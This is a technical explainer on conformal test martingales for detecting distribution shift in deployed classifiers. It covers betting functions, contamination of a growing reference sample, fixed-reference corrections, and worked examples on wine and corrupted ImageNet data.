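The p-values are independent of each other, but not of the earlier scores. If the first score is so high that only one in-distribution input in 1,000 exceeds it, the second p-value will be above 0.5 with probability 0.999. A gambler who knew the first score was extreme could make money from this even if the distribution had not shifted, so bets must depend only on earlier p-values. Vovk points out that if the game had to be fair to a gambler who sees the raw observations, the only martingale valid for every exchangeable distribution would be a constant one.

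### Which scores are allowed

The proof does not depend on what the score measures. Even a score that assigned each image a random number would give uniform p-values, though it could not detect a shift. The choice of score affects the test's power, its ability to detect a shift, but not its validity, as long as the score is fixed before anyone sees the reference sample and the stream, or the monitor recomputes it from all the data so far in a way that ignores their order.

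Fedorova and colleagues used a score of the second kind in their test on the USPS digits. They divided the distance from a digit to the nearest other digit with the same label by the distance to the nearest digit with a different label. A "4" that looks more like the 9s than the other 4s gets a high score. After each arrival they recomputed the score of every digit so far, so they treated old and new digits alike. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) extends the independence proof to a related setting, again for scores that treat the data symmetrically.

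A score that breaks the symmetry can produce false alarms. In an extreme case, the score is the input's position in the stream, so each new input has the highest score so far and the nth input's p-value is at most 1/n. Less obvious failures can come from the code. Vovk used a measure of distance between images that could change depending on which image came first. Fast implementations of the nearest-neighbour score are valid only if the distances in both directions are equal, so Vovk averaged the two.

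Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that only one kind of score, the likelihood ratio, keeps all the information in the raw data about a change. This ratio is the probability density of the input after the change divided by its density before. Any other score can lengthen the detection delay. The result is hard to use directly because operators rarely know what the shifted inputs will look like. In *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) approximated the ratio by averaging over a range of possible changes. A wrong guess about the change delays detection but does not cause extra false alarms.

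A monitor based on p-values uses only the scores, so it misses any change that leaves their distribution unchanged. This is sometimes desirable. Vovk and colleagues scored each example by the error of a prediction algorithm, and they note that this score will not reveal a change in the inputs that the algorithm handles well. They see no harm in that, since the algorithm does not need retraining. An operator who wants to detect such a change can use a score that does not depend on the predictions, such as the distance to the nearest training example.

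Some shifts change the distribution of p-values but not their average. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* gives the example of normally distributed scores whose spread changes while their mean stays the same. If the standard deviation doubles, about 41% of the p-values just after the change fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 10% before. The extra high and low values balance out, so the average stays at 0.5. A bet only on small p-values can miss much of this pattern.

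### The inductive version

Recomputing every score after every arrival takes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 score calculations over 1,000 inputs, and if the score comes from a neural network, each arrival could also require retraining. The inductive version avoids this by splitting the in-distribution data into two parts. One part trains the score, which then stays fixed, and the other is the initial reference sample. The monitor computes one score per input, and the reference sample still grows. Volkhonskiy and colleagues add that this version can score a batch of inputs in parallel. In their simulations, the method remained valid even with training sets of one to five observations.

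The training examples and the reference sample must not overlap. If the score is the distance to the nearest training example and the reference sample consists of the training examples, every reference score is 0, because each example is its own nearest neighbour. Almost every new input scores above 0, so the first one would get a p-value close to 0 even if the distribution had not changed. Neural networks can cause a milder form of the same problem, because they often fit their training data better than new data from the same distribution.

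Vovk and colleagues demonstrated the inductive version on a dataset of 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines, predicting each wine's quality rating from eleven properties such as alcohol content. They set aside 1,599 white wines as a test stream with no change in distribution and split the other 3,299 into three parts of about 1,100. They used each part in turn as the reference sample and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the other two. The score was the true rating minus the predicted one. When the red wines followed the reference sample, the wealth began to rise sharply soon after the first red wine and reached about 10⁷⁰ for all three splits. The wealth declined when the held-out white wines followed instead.

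For OOD detection, an existing classifier usually supplies a fixed score already, so the operator only needs a fresh in-distribution sample to rank against.

### Contamination of the growing reference

Adding each new input to the reference set makes the p-values independent before a shift but less sensitive to it afterwards, because later shifted inputs are compared with earlier shifted ones and so look less unusual. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*.

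Suppose 300 normal inputs come before the shift, and every shifted input scores higher than every normal one. When the k-th shifted input arrives, none of the 300 normal scores is higher. Its place among the k shifted scores is random, so on average (k − 1)/2 of them are higher. Adding ½, the average value of θ, gives k/2. The expected p-value is therefore

E[p] = (k/2) / (300 + k).

| Shifted inputs so far (k) | Share of shifted inputs among all inputs | Expected p-value |
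|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.002 |
| 30 | 9% | 0.045 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.125 |
| 300 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 900 | 75% | 0.375 |
| 3,000 | 91% | 0.455 |

As shifted inputs accumulate among the earlier values used for ranking, the p-values of new shifted inputs drift back toward 0.5, the expected value under the null hypothesis, and the monitor gradually comes to treat these inputs as normal. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) describes the p-values after a change as concentrated near zero, which is true only at first. Its simulation has 500 normal values followed by 1,500 shifted ones. Even if every shifted value exceeded every normal one, the expected p-value would rise to 0.375 by the end.

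The calculation extends to scores that separate the two groups imperfectly. Let n be the number of normal inputs, including the initial reference sample, and let A be the score's AUROC. Each normal score is higher than the new one with probability 1 − A, so on average n(1 − A) of them are higher, which leads to

½ − E[p] = (A − ½) × n/(n + k).

The gap between the expected p-value and ½ starts near A − ½ and halves by the time there are as many shifted inputs as normal ones, no matter how good the score is.

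Shaer and colleagues simulated a case of this kind, with 100 reference scores, 300 normal inputs and 2,000 shifted ones. The scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the shift raised their mean from 0 to 1, giving an AUROC of 0.76. By the formula, the expected p-value should fall from 0.5 to 0.24 at the shift and climb back to 0.46 by the end. Their plot of recent p-values, which uses the opposite direction, shows a matching jump upwards and then a slow return towards 0.5.

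Contamination does little damage when the score separates the groups well. In the example with 300 normal inputs, the first 300 shifted inputs all have p-values of at most 0.5. On an unchanged stream, 20 such values in a row have a probability below one in a million, so a reasonable monitor would raise the alarm long before the reference filled up. The damage is greater with a weak score and few normal inputs. With an AUROC of 0.6 and 20 normal inputs, the gap shrinks from about 0.1 to 0.01 after 180 shifted inputs, whereas with 2,000 normal inputs it would still be 0.092.

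Early shifts are therefore the hardest to detect with a growing reference. If the shift is present from the first item and there is no earlier reference sample, n and the gap are both 0. The stream is then exchangeable, and, as Volkhonskiy and colleagues note, a conformal martingale cannot detect the shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulates a harmful shift that is present from the start and one that begins shortly after deployment, with 50 runs of each. The martingales did not grow in the first case, and many missed the shift in the second.

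Waiting longer does not necessarily produce more evidence of a shift. When Vovk and colleagues replaced the signed prediction error with its absolute value in their wine data, the wealth in one of the three splits stopped growing after roughly 900 red wines, which had become what they call "a new normal". Shaer and colleagues add that standard conformal martingales have no general guarantee of ever detecting a shift, however long it lasts.

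*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that, in practice, shifts rarely begin at the start of deployment. Every normal input before the shift slows the contamination, and a large initial reference sample gives the same protection from the first day.

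## Betting against uniform p-values

Because conformal p-values from a growing reference set are independent and uniform under the null hypothesis, a gambler can bet on them without knowing anything about the distribution of the inputs. After a shift, the p-values usually stop being uniform, and the gambler makes money if the bets suit the new pattern.

### Any density is a fair bet

Before each p-value arrives, the gambler chooses a betting function f, which assigns a nonnegative factor f(p) to every possible p-value p. If p is uniform, the expected factor is the area under the graph of f, so the bet is fair if

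∫₀¹ f(p) dp = 1.

A nonnegative function with area 1 is a probability density. Every density on [0, 1] is therefore a fair bet, and the constant density f(p) = 1 amounts to not betting. The wealth after n p-values is

Wₙ = f₁(p₁) × f₂(p₂) × … × fₙ(pₙ).

This process is called a conformal test martingale. Fedorova and colleagues recommend betting functions that are never 0, because a single factor of 0 leaves the gambler with nothing to bet for the rest of the stream.

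Conservative p-values, which leave out the random number that breaks ties, limit the choice of bets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that the wealth is still a supermartingale if the scores are all distinct and no betting function increases with p. Betting on large p-values can break this guarantee. With nine reference scores, the conservative p-value is 0.1, 0.2, … or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.55. The betting function f(p) = ½ + p integrates to 1, but it multiplies the wealth by 1.05 on average. With 999 reference scores, the average factor is only 1.0005.

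### Power bets

The oldest betting function for conformal p-values is the power bet,

f(p) = εp^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1.

The power martingale grows quickly when p-values are small. With ε = 0.5, each p-value multiplies it by 1/(2√p), and three small p-values are enough to raise an alarm at α = 0.05, where the threshold is 20.

| p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
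| 0.09 | 1.67 | 20.8 |

The gambler loses money on every p-value above 0.25, and a p-value near 1 halves the wealth.

The best ε depends on the shift. A low ε pays more for tiny p-values and less for moderately small ones. For the three p-values in the table, ε = 0.29 would have produced the highest wealth, 34.9, but the gambler could not have known that beforehand. The simple mixture avoids the choice by spreading the starting money evenly over all values of ε between 0 and 1 and letting each share grow at its own rate. The total wealth is the average over all power bets:

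Wₙ = ∫₀¹ (εp₁^(ε−1) × … × εpₙ^(ε−1)) dε.

In the example, the mixture's value is 15.1, so it would not yet have raised the alarm. The loss from hedging matters less over a long run of shifted inputs, because the mixture falls behind the best ε only slowly, whereas the loss from a badly chosen ε compounds with every input.

### Why log-wealth is the thing to maximise

Choosing the bet with the highest expected factor after a shift leads to ruin. Suppose that 60% of the shifted scores land above the old median, as in the toy detector. A gambler multiplies their wealth by 1 + λ if a score lands above the median and by 1 − λ if it lands below. The expected factor is 1 + 0.2λ, which is largest at λ = 1. A gambler who bets this way loses everything at the first score below the median and has a 0.6% chance of surviving ten inputs.

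Wealth is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

log Wₙ = log f₁(p₁) + … + log fₙ(pₙ).

If the gambler keeps the same betting function and the p-values are independent draws from one distribution, the average of these terms approaches the expected log factor, which therefore determines how fast the wealth grows in the long run. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, call this quantity e-power and note that maximising it is essentially the Kelly criterion from portfolio selection.

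In the toy example, the expected log factor is 0.6 log(1 + λ) + 0.4 log(1 − λ). It is highest at λ = 0.2, which gives the factors 1.2 and 0.8. The log-wealth then grows by about 0.02 per input on average, and since the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, an alarm takes roughly 150 inputs. At λ = 0.4, twice the best value, the expected log factor is slightly negative, so the wealth slowly shrinks towards zero even though each bet has a positive expected gain.

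The winning factors are ratios of probabilities: 1.2 is 0.6/0.5 and 0.8 is 0.4/0.5. The same rule holds for p-values. Their density is 1 before the shift, so the best betting function is simply their density ρ after the shift. The proof uses the fact that log x is at most x − 1. For any other betting function f,

∫ρ log f − ∫ρ log ρ = ∫ρ log(f/ρ) ≤ ∫ρ (f/ρ − 1) = 1 − 1 = 0.

f falls short by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ρ and f, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* that, with a growing reference, the density of a shifted p-value generally depends on the p-values before it, so the best betting function changes from one input to the next.

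Log-wealth tends to fall before a shift occurs. *Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection* (Dai and Bouguelia, 2018) derives this from Jensen's inequality: the expected logarithm of a factor is at most the logarithm of its expected value, which is 0 for a fair bet. With the power bet at ε = 0.5, typical wealth shrinks by about 18% per normal input, and if a shift comes late, the gambler has to win back the accumulated loss.

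### Estimating the density from past p-values

ρ is unknown in advance, so after each new p-value, the plug-in bet estimates the density of the p-values seen so far and uses the estimate as the next betting function. A bad estimate slows detection but does not make the bet unfair.

Fedorova and colleagues, who introduced the method, place a small bell curve over each past p-value and add the curves up. Curves near 0 or 1 would extend outside [0, 1], so they first mirror every p-value at both ends, then cut off whatever lies outside the interval and rescale the result to area 1. They prove that in the long run the plug-in bet grows at least as fast as any fixed, positive and continuous betting function. The proof assumes that the p-values settle into a stable distribution and that the estimate converges to its density. These assumptions don't determine how quickly an alarm comes. If the reference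 set keeps growing, the p-values can settle back into a uniform distribution even after a lasting shift.

They compared the plug-in bet with the simple mixture on two datasets, the USPS digits and Statlog Satellite, and gave both bets the same p-values. Statlog Satellite contains 6,435 patches of 3 × 3 pixels from a satellite picture, each with a label for its central pixel. The table gives the final wealth with the examples in their original order.

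| Data | Simple mixture | Plug-in bet |
|---|---|---|
| USPS, all 9,298 examples | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁸ |
| Satellite, all 6,435 examples | 560 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Satellite, first 1,000 examples | 0.013 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

On USPS, the estimated density looked much like a power bet, so the plug-in bet's flexibility only reduced its capital. The Satellite p-values had two peaks, and power bets lost capital on p-values near the second peak. After 1,000 examples, the mixture of power bets had lost almost all its capital, while the plug-in bet's capital was far above any reasonable threshold. When the examples were shuffled, both methods ended near 0.01 on both datasets. Two datasets are too few to show how often such patterns occur, but Fedorova and colleagues describe one way p-values can cluster near 1. If the examples are noisy versions of a few ideal shapes and the noise decreases over time,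 new examples look more typical than old ones.

A histogram is a simpler estimate. Ding and colleagues divide [0, 1] into J equal bins and count the earlier p-values in each. If Nⱼ of the n − 1 earlier p-values fell into bin j, the factor for a new p-value in that bin is

f(p) = J × (Nⱼ + ½) / (n − 1 + J/2).

If eight of 20 earlier p-values fell in the lowest of five bins, another p-value in that bin multiplies the wealth by 5 × 8.5/22.5 = 1.89. Adding half a count to each bin keeps the wealth above zero, since a p-value in an empty bin still multiplies it by 0.11. The first p-value multiplies the wealth by 1, whichever bin it falls in.

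Dai and Bouguelia instead fit a Beta density, whose two parameters they calculate from the mean and variance of the p-values. This takes little computation but suits only distributions with a single peak. They use the density in a test that adds up gains instead of multiplying factors. All such estimates need data before they are useful. According to *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, in the documentation of the MAPIE software package, the package's plug-in method reacts to more kinds of change than its alternative but needs a warm-up period.

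Ding and colleagues also lower the alarm threshold. Using only uniform random numbers, they simulate a betting rule's wealth on many unchanged streams of a chosen length. They record the highest wealth in each stream and set the threshold so that only about a fraction α of these maxima exceed it. The false-alarm probability is then at most α up to that length, whereas the threshold 1/α from Ville's inequality also covers an endless stream.

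### Linear bets and the online Newton step

A linear bet has a single adjustable number, η:

f(p) = 1 + η(½ − p), with η between −2 and 2.

A positive η is a bet on small p-values and a negative η a bet on large ones. With η = 1, the p-values 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 give factors of 1.49, 1.46 and 1.41, so the wealth reaches only 3.1, compared with 20.8 for the power bet. No factor can exceed 1.5 at this η, so reaching the alarm threshold of 20 takes at least eight inputs. Linear bets are therefore slow to react to a few extreme inputs.

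They are better suited to small, persistent changes. Let δ be the gap between ½ and the average p-value after the shift. When δ is small, the best η is about 12δ, and log-wealth then grows by about 6δ² per input. Just after a shift, δ equals the score's AUROC minus ½. With an AUROC of 0.6, log-wealth therefore grows by about 0.06 per input and the alarm comes after about 50 inputs. With an AUROC of 0.55, the alarm takes about 200 inputs. These figures assume that the gambler knows the best η and that shifted inputs do not contaminate the reference.

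In practice the gambler has to learn η. A common method is the online Newton step, which adjusts η after each p-value in the direction that would have made the last bet more profitable. It first computes the slope of the last log factor,

uₜ = (½ − pₜ) / (1 + ηₜ(½ − pₜ)),

and then sets

ηₜ₊₁ = ηₜ + c × uₜ / (1 + u₁² + … + uₜ²),

where c is a positive constant. If the result lies outside the allowed range, the gambler uses the nearest allowed value. A small p-value makes uₜ positive and raises η. The sum in the denominator keeps growing, so the adjustments get smaller over time.

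After T inputs, the log-wealth is below that of the best constant η in hindsight by at most an amount proportional to log T. Xu and colleagues note that this holds even if an adversary chooses the data. However, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* points out that the best constant bet is a poor benchmark if a long normal period precedes the shift. Shaer and colleagues use the online Newton step for bets against a fixed reference sample, with a penalty for the sample's estimation error. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* uses it for bets on ranks.

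Xu and colleagues found a better method for a related problem, testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. Their tests learn during the run which feature separates the samples, so early gains come from a poor version of the feature and understate the gains possible later. They re-estimate the gain on each past observation using a feature learned from all the others. Combined with limits on early bets, this improved detection by more than 5% over the online Newton step on some problems. A monitor with a fixed score doesn't learn a feature during the run, so it may not benefit from this method.

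### The Simple Jumper

The Simple Jumper, which Vovk and colleagues used in their wine study, combines three linear bets and moves money between them.

1. Put one third of the starting money into each of three accounts. The first always bets with η = 1 and the second with η = −1. The third does not bet.
2. Before each p-value arrives, take a fraction J from every account and divide the collected money equally among the three. Vovk and colleagues set J, the jumping rate, to 0.01.
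3. When the p-value arrives, multiply each account by the factor from its own bet.
4. Add up the accounts to get the wealth, and return to step 2.

Moving money between accounts does not change the total, so the game is still fair. After the p-values 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, the total wealth is 1.00, 1.15 and 1.40. The first p-value leaves it unchanged because the first account's gain cancels the second account's loss. The redistribution leaves at least 1/300 of the total in every account, so the second account can grow to hold most of the money if the p-values later become large.

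*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) calls the Simple Jumper "by no means the optimal version" of a conformal test martingale. Its main weakness is that all its bets are linear, so its capital grows only if the average p-value moves away from ½. *Conformal testing* (2021) reports that the Simple Jumper performs poorly on binary sequences in which each value depends on the one before. Such dependence need not change the average p-value.

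In a second experiment on the wine data, Vovk and colleagues measured detection delays. In each of 1,000 runs, they trained a prediction algorithm on 1,000 white wines, used another 1,000 white wines as the reference sample, and then introduced 1,000 red wines. The betting started on the reference wines, so the Jumper usually had some losses to recover when the red wines began. The table gives the median number of red wines before the wealth reached 100, for two scores based on the error in the predicted quality rating.

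| Prediction algorithm | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55 | 88 |
| Random forest | 70 | 222 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92 | 192 |
| Support vector regression | 156 | 720 |

The neural network's predictions deteriorated most on red wines, and its errors also led to the fastest alarms. The absolute error, which doesn't show whether a rating was too high or too low, led to slower alarms for every algorithm. With support vector regression, at least a quarter of the runs had no alarm within the 1,000 red wines.

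The fastest score, with a median delay of 29 wines, was based on the distance from a wine's chemical measurements to the nearest training example. It is the closest of these scores to OOD detection because it does not use the ratings and so needs no labels while the monitor runs.

### Polynomial bets on spread and skew

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, uses shifted Legendre polynomials to extend the Simple Jumper to shifts that leave the average p-value at ½, such as a change in the spread of the scores. The first three are

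P₁(p) = 2p − 1,
P₂(p) = 6p² − 6p + 1,
P₃(p) = 20p³ − 30p² + 12p − 1.

The betting function is f(p) = 1 + εPₖ(p). Each polynomial integrates to 0 over [0, 1] and stays between −1 and 1, so the bet is fair for any ε between −1 and 1. P₁ gives the linear bet. With P₂ and ε = ½, the factor is 1.5 at both ends of the interval and 0.75 in the middle, so it is a bet on wider spread. With P₂ and a negative ε, it is a bet on p-values near ½. P₃ is for changes in skewness, which is how lopsided the distribution is. The jumper for each polynomial has five accounts, with ε equal to −½, −¼, 0, ¼ and ½.

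The next table gives the expected growth in log-wealth per input for fixed bets on normally distributed scores, assuming a very large, uncontaminated reference sample. The linear bet uses η = ±1 and the P₂ bet uses ε = ±½, with the sign that gives more growth for each shift. The last column gives the growth from betting with the true density, which is the highest expected growth any bet can achieve.

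| Change in the scores | Power bet, ε = 0.5 | Linear bet | P₂ bet | True density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by one standard deviation | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Mean falls by one standard deviation | −0.51 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation doubles | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Standard deviation halves | −0.31 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Linear bets lose money whether the spread widens or narrows. The power bet makes money when the spread widens, because it gains more on the very small p-values than it loses on the large ones, but it loses money when inputs become more typical. The P₂ bet makes money in all four cases, though slowly when only the mean changes.

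Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use a family of bets that covers every departure from uniformity:

f(p) = 1 + θ(1 − a) if p ≤ a, and 1 − θa otherwise, with θ between −½ and ½.

With a = 0.05 and θ = ½, a p-value of at most 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.475, and any larger one multiplies it by 0.975. If the p-values are not uniform, the share of them below some cut-off a differs from a, and a bet at that cut-off has a positive expected gain. The gambler still has to find such a cut-off or spread money over many.

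Hallberg Szabadváry combines several polynomials by multiplying their bets, with a correction to keep the area at 1 if there are three or more. The product version has an account for every combination of ε values, which makes 125 accounts for three polynomials and 625 for four. Each account receives only a tiny part of the redistributed money, so the jumper adapts more slowly. The variational version runs a separate jumper for each polynomial, which makes 15 accounts for three polynomials. It computes each jumper's average ε, weighted by the money in the accounts, and uses these averages to place one combined bet.

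Both versions used a nearest-neighbour score and ran on all 6,497 wines, with the first 1,599 as the initial reference. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the final wealth, so 39.4 means 10³⁹·⁴.

| Order of the wines | P₁ only | P₂ only | Product, P₁ to P₃ | Variational, P₁ to P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | −8.4 | −6.1 | −18.4 | −19.1 |
| Red, then white | 39.4 | 10.4 | 50.9 | 49.3 |
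| White, then red | 32.4 | 5.3 | 40.5 | 38.3 |
| Original order | 56.2 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 88.9 |

The combined bets earned the most under every shift, and the variational version, which needs less computation, nearly matched the product. On shuffled data, the combined methods' final wealth was at least ten orders of magnitude lower than that of P₁, although Hallberg Szabadváry writes that they do not lose substantially more. That loss would matter if a shift came afterwards. A composite version limits the loss by dividing the money among five jumping rates, from 0.0001 to 1. At a rate of 1, the accounts are equal before every bet, so their gains and losses cancel out and this fifth of the money is never lost. On the wines in their original order, the composite still reached about 10¹⁰⁰.

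A large final wealth does not imply a much earlier alarm, because most of the growth happens after the wealth crosses the threshold. Hallberg Szabadváry also measured delays over 1,000 random splits of the wine data, with three monitors per split and the absolute error of a random forest as the score. Adding P₂ to P₁ reduced the median delay from 165 to 141 red wines at a threshold of one million, but only from 86 to 83 at a threshold of 100. Vovk and colleagues varied the score while keeping the betting rule and the threshold of 100 fixed, and the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 wines.

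## Comparing every input with a fixed reference sample

A fixed reference prevents contamination, because the monitor compares every input with the same n in-distribution scores. In the simulation by Shaer and colleagues, where the mean score rises by one standard deviation, the expected p-value then stays near 0.24 after the shift instead of climbing back towards ½. But the p-values become dependent, so bets designed for independent, uniform p-values are no longer fair.

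### Why a reused reference causes false alarms

Every random sample is slightly unrepresentative. With a reference sample of 100 scores, typically about 45% or 55% of normal inputs score above the sample median, instead of 50%. Suppose the figure is 55%. If normal inputs were added to the reference, the error would gradually shrink, but with a fixed reference it persists, and a gambler who notices the excess can profit from it. With the best factors, 1.1 above the median and 0.9 below, log-wealth grows by about 0.005 per input on average. The wealth therefore reaches 20 after roughly 600 inputs, even though the distribution of inputs has not changed.

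A larger reference sample only postpones the false alarm. For a reference sample of size n, the typical error is proportional to 1/√n and the growth rate to 1/n, so the alarm comes after roughly 6n inputs. To demonstrate the problem, Shaer and colleagues drew the reference sample and the stream from the same normal distribution, then bet on the fixed-reference ranks as if they were independent and uniform. In 100 trials at each reference size, the share of false alarms exceeded α even for large reference samples.

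Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) prove in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that any two p-values computed from the same n reference scores have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). For 1,000 reference scores this is only about 0.001, but it applies to every pair, so its effect grows with the number of inputs. They examine Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. With a large reference sample and three times as many inputs as reference scores, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. The rate approaches 50% as the ratio of inputs to reference scores grows.

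These rates are averages over all possible reference samples, but an operator usually has only one. By Bates and colleagues' formula, the 20.5% rises to about 53% if the reference sample is unlucky by one standard deviation, and falls to less than 0.1% if it is lucky by the same amount.

The dependence has the same form for every continuous distribution and every fixed score. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that this makes the p-values easy to simulate using only uniform random numbers. A monitor can therefore correct for the dependence exactly. It can instead leave a margin for the reference sample's error, as Shaer and colleagues do.

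### A bet that pays for the reference sample's error

Their method, the conditional conformal test martingale, works as follows.

1. For each new score x, compute its placement u, the share of reference scores at or below x. Placements run in the opposite direction to p-values, so an unusual input has a placement near 1. The function that turns scores into placements is the empirical distribution function of the reference sample. It estimates the true distribution function F, which gives the probability that a normal score is at or below x.
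2. Bound the error of this estimate. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of reference sample, the placement differs from F(x) by at most ε at every x, where

   ε = √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

3. Choose a bet size η between −1 and 1 from the past placements, and multiply the wealth by

   f(u) = 1 + κ × (η(u − ½) − |η|ε), with κ = 1/(½ + ε).

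4. Raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

The term η(u − ½) is the linear bet from the previous section with its direction reversed. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* compares the term |η|ε to a tax that the gambler pays whatever the outcome. The constant κ keeps the factor between 0 and 2.

The tax offsets the error in the reference sample. For a continuous score, F(X) is uniform under the null hypothesis, so its mean is ½. If the DKW bound holds, the average placement of normal inputs is within ε of ½. The gambler can therefore gain at most |η|ε per input on average from the error, and the tax cancels this gain. The wealth is then a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies.

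The tax also determines which shifts the monitor can detect. Shaer and colleagues prove that an alarm is certain to come eventually if the average placement after the shift differs from ½ by more than ε. If Δ is the amount left over after subtracting ε, the expected delay is at most of the order of

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(αΔ)).

The average placement of shifted inputs equals the score's AUROC against the reference sample, so the condition sets a minimum AUROC. The table uses δ = 0.1.

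| Reference scores | Band width ε | AUROC needed for an upward shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.54 |
| 4,000 | 0.019 | 0.52 |

Halving the tax takes four times as many reference scores. With 1,000 reference scores and η = ½, a placement of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.34. With 20, it multiplies the wealth by only 1.08, and a placement of 0.7 reduces the wealth. Even if every shifted input scores above the whole reference sample, a constant bet of ½ needs nine inputs to reach a wealth of 20 with 1,000 reference scores, and 22 inputs with 20 reference scores.

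The DKW bound is stricter than this bet requires. It limits the largest error at any score, but the gambler's gain depends only on the average error, which has a standard deviation of 1/√(12n). With δ = 0.1, the tax is about 4.2 times this standard deviation for any reference size. For continuous scores, false alarms should therefore be much rarer than the guarantee allows, but detection is slower than it needs to be. Shaer and colleagues' method also allows bands whose width varies with the placement.

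They learn η with the online Newton step, keep it between −½ and ½, and place no bet when |η| falls below a small cut-off. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* replaces this procedure with a portfolio that restarts its bets, mainly to detect late shifts faster.

### Results on corrupted ImageNet images

Shaer and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C at the highest of its five severity levels. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet photographs. The score was the entropy of the class probabilities from a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. The reference samples contained clean images, and every image in the stream was corrupted. They ran the test ten times for each corruption, with different random orderings.

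The conditional martingale detected the corruptions faster than the growing reference when it had at least 500 reference images, and its advantage increased with sample size. With 100 reference images, it had no such advantage and missed the shift in nine of 150 runs on streams of 37,500 images, while the growing reference missed it in four. All the misses involved "digital" corruptions, which change the entropy least. Shaer and colleagues therefore recommend a reference sample of about 500.

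These tests favour the fixed reference in one respect, because the shift is present from the first image, which is the hardest case for a growing reference. Both methods used their first 50 images as a warm-up and placed no bets on them, so their delays include 50 corrupted images that could not count towards an alarm.

When *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* repeated the experiment with clean images before the corrupted ones, the conditional martingale's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. The growing reference's rate was 10% with 4,000 reference images and at least 500 clean images in the stream. The experiment used only ten random seeds, so the 10% rate could come from a single unlucky ordering.

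### Exact odds for the next rank

Kuang and Xia, who wrote *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by calculating exactly how the ranks depend on each other. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 slots, from below the lowest score to above the highest. Let Nⱼ be the number of earlier stream inputs that fell into slot j. If nothing has changed, the probability that the tth input falls into slot j, given the slots of all earlier inputs, is

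πⱼ = (1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t).

To derive this, we replace every score x with F(x), which does not change any rank. Under the null hypothesis, the reference and stream scores are then independent and uniform on [0, 1].

1. Before the tth input arrives, there are n reference points and t − 1 stream points. Together they cut the interval into n + t small gaps.
2. The new point is equally likely to take any place in the order of all n + t points, so it falls into each small gap with probability 1/(n + t). This remains true for someone who knows the order of the earlier points.
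3. A slot that contains Nⱼ stream points consists of 1 + Nⱼ small gaps. Adding up their probabilities gives the formula.

Kuang and Xia derive the same result from the lengths of the slots. If the lengths W₁, …, Wₙ₊₁ were known, each input would fall into slot j with probability Wⱼ, independently of the other inputs. The lengths are unknown, but before the stream starts, every way of dividing the interval is equally likely, so the lengths have a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. Each input in slot j raises that slot's parameter by 1, so the slot's expected length given the past inputs is (1 + Nⱼ)/(n + t). A slot that has already received many inputs is probably wide, so it is likely to receive more.

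The same law describes Pólya's urn, which appears in an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. A marble drawn at random from the urn is replaced with two of the same colour, so each draw makes that colour more likely to come up again. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) had already proved that p-values from one fixed reference sample behave like draws from an urn with n + 1 colours. The proof requires only that the scores are exchangeable and have no ties. Kuang and Xia turned the law into a sequential test.

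Before each input, the gambler uses only past ranks to assign a probability qⱼ to each slot j. If the input falls into slot j, the wealth is multiplied by qⱼ/πⱼ. Under the null hypothesis, the expected factor is the sum of πⱼ × qⱼ/πⱼ over all slots, which equals 1. The wealth is therefore a martingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α and raises a false alarm is at most α for every distribution. The method breaks ties between scores at random.

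Suppose there are four reference scores, and every input's score falls in the top slot, above all four. A gambler assigns that slot a probability of ½ each time.

| Input | Probability of the top slot if nothing has changed | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 1.17 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 4/8 | 1 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5/9 | 0.9 | 3.94 |

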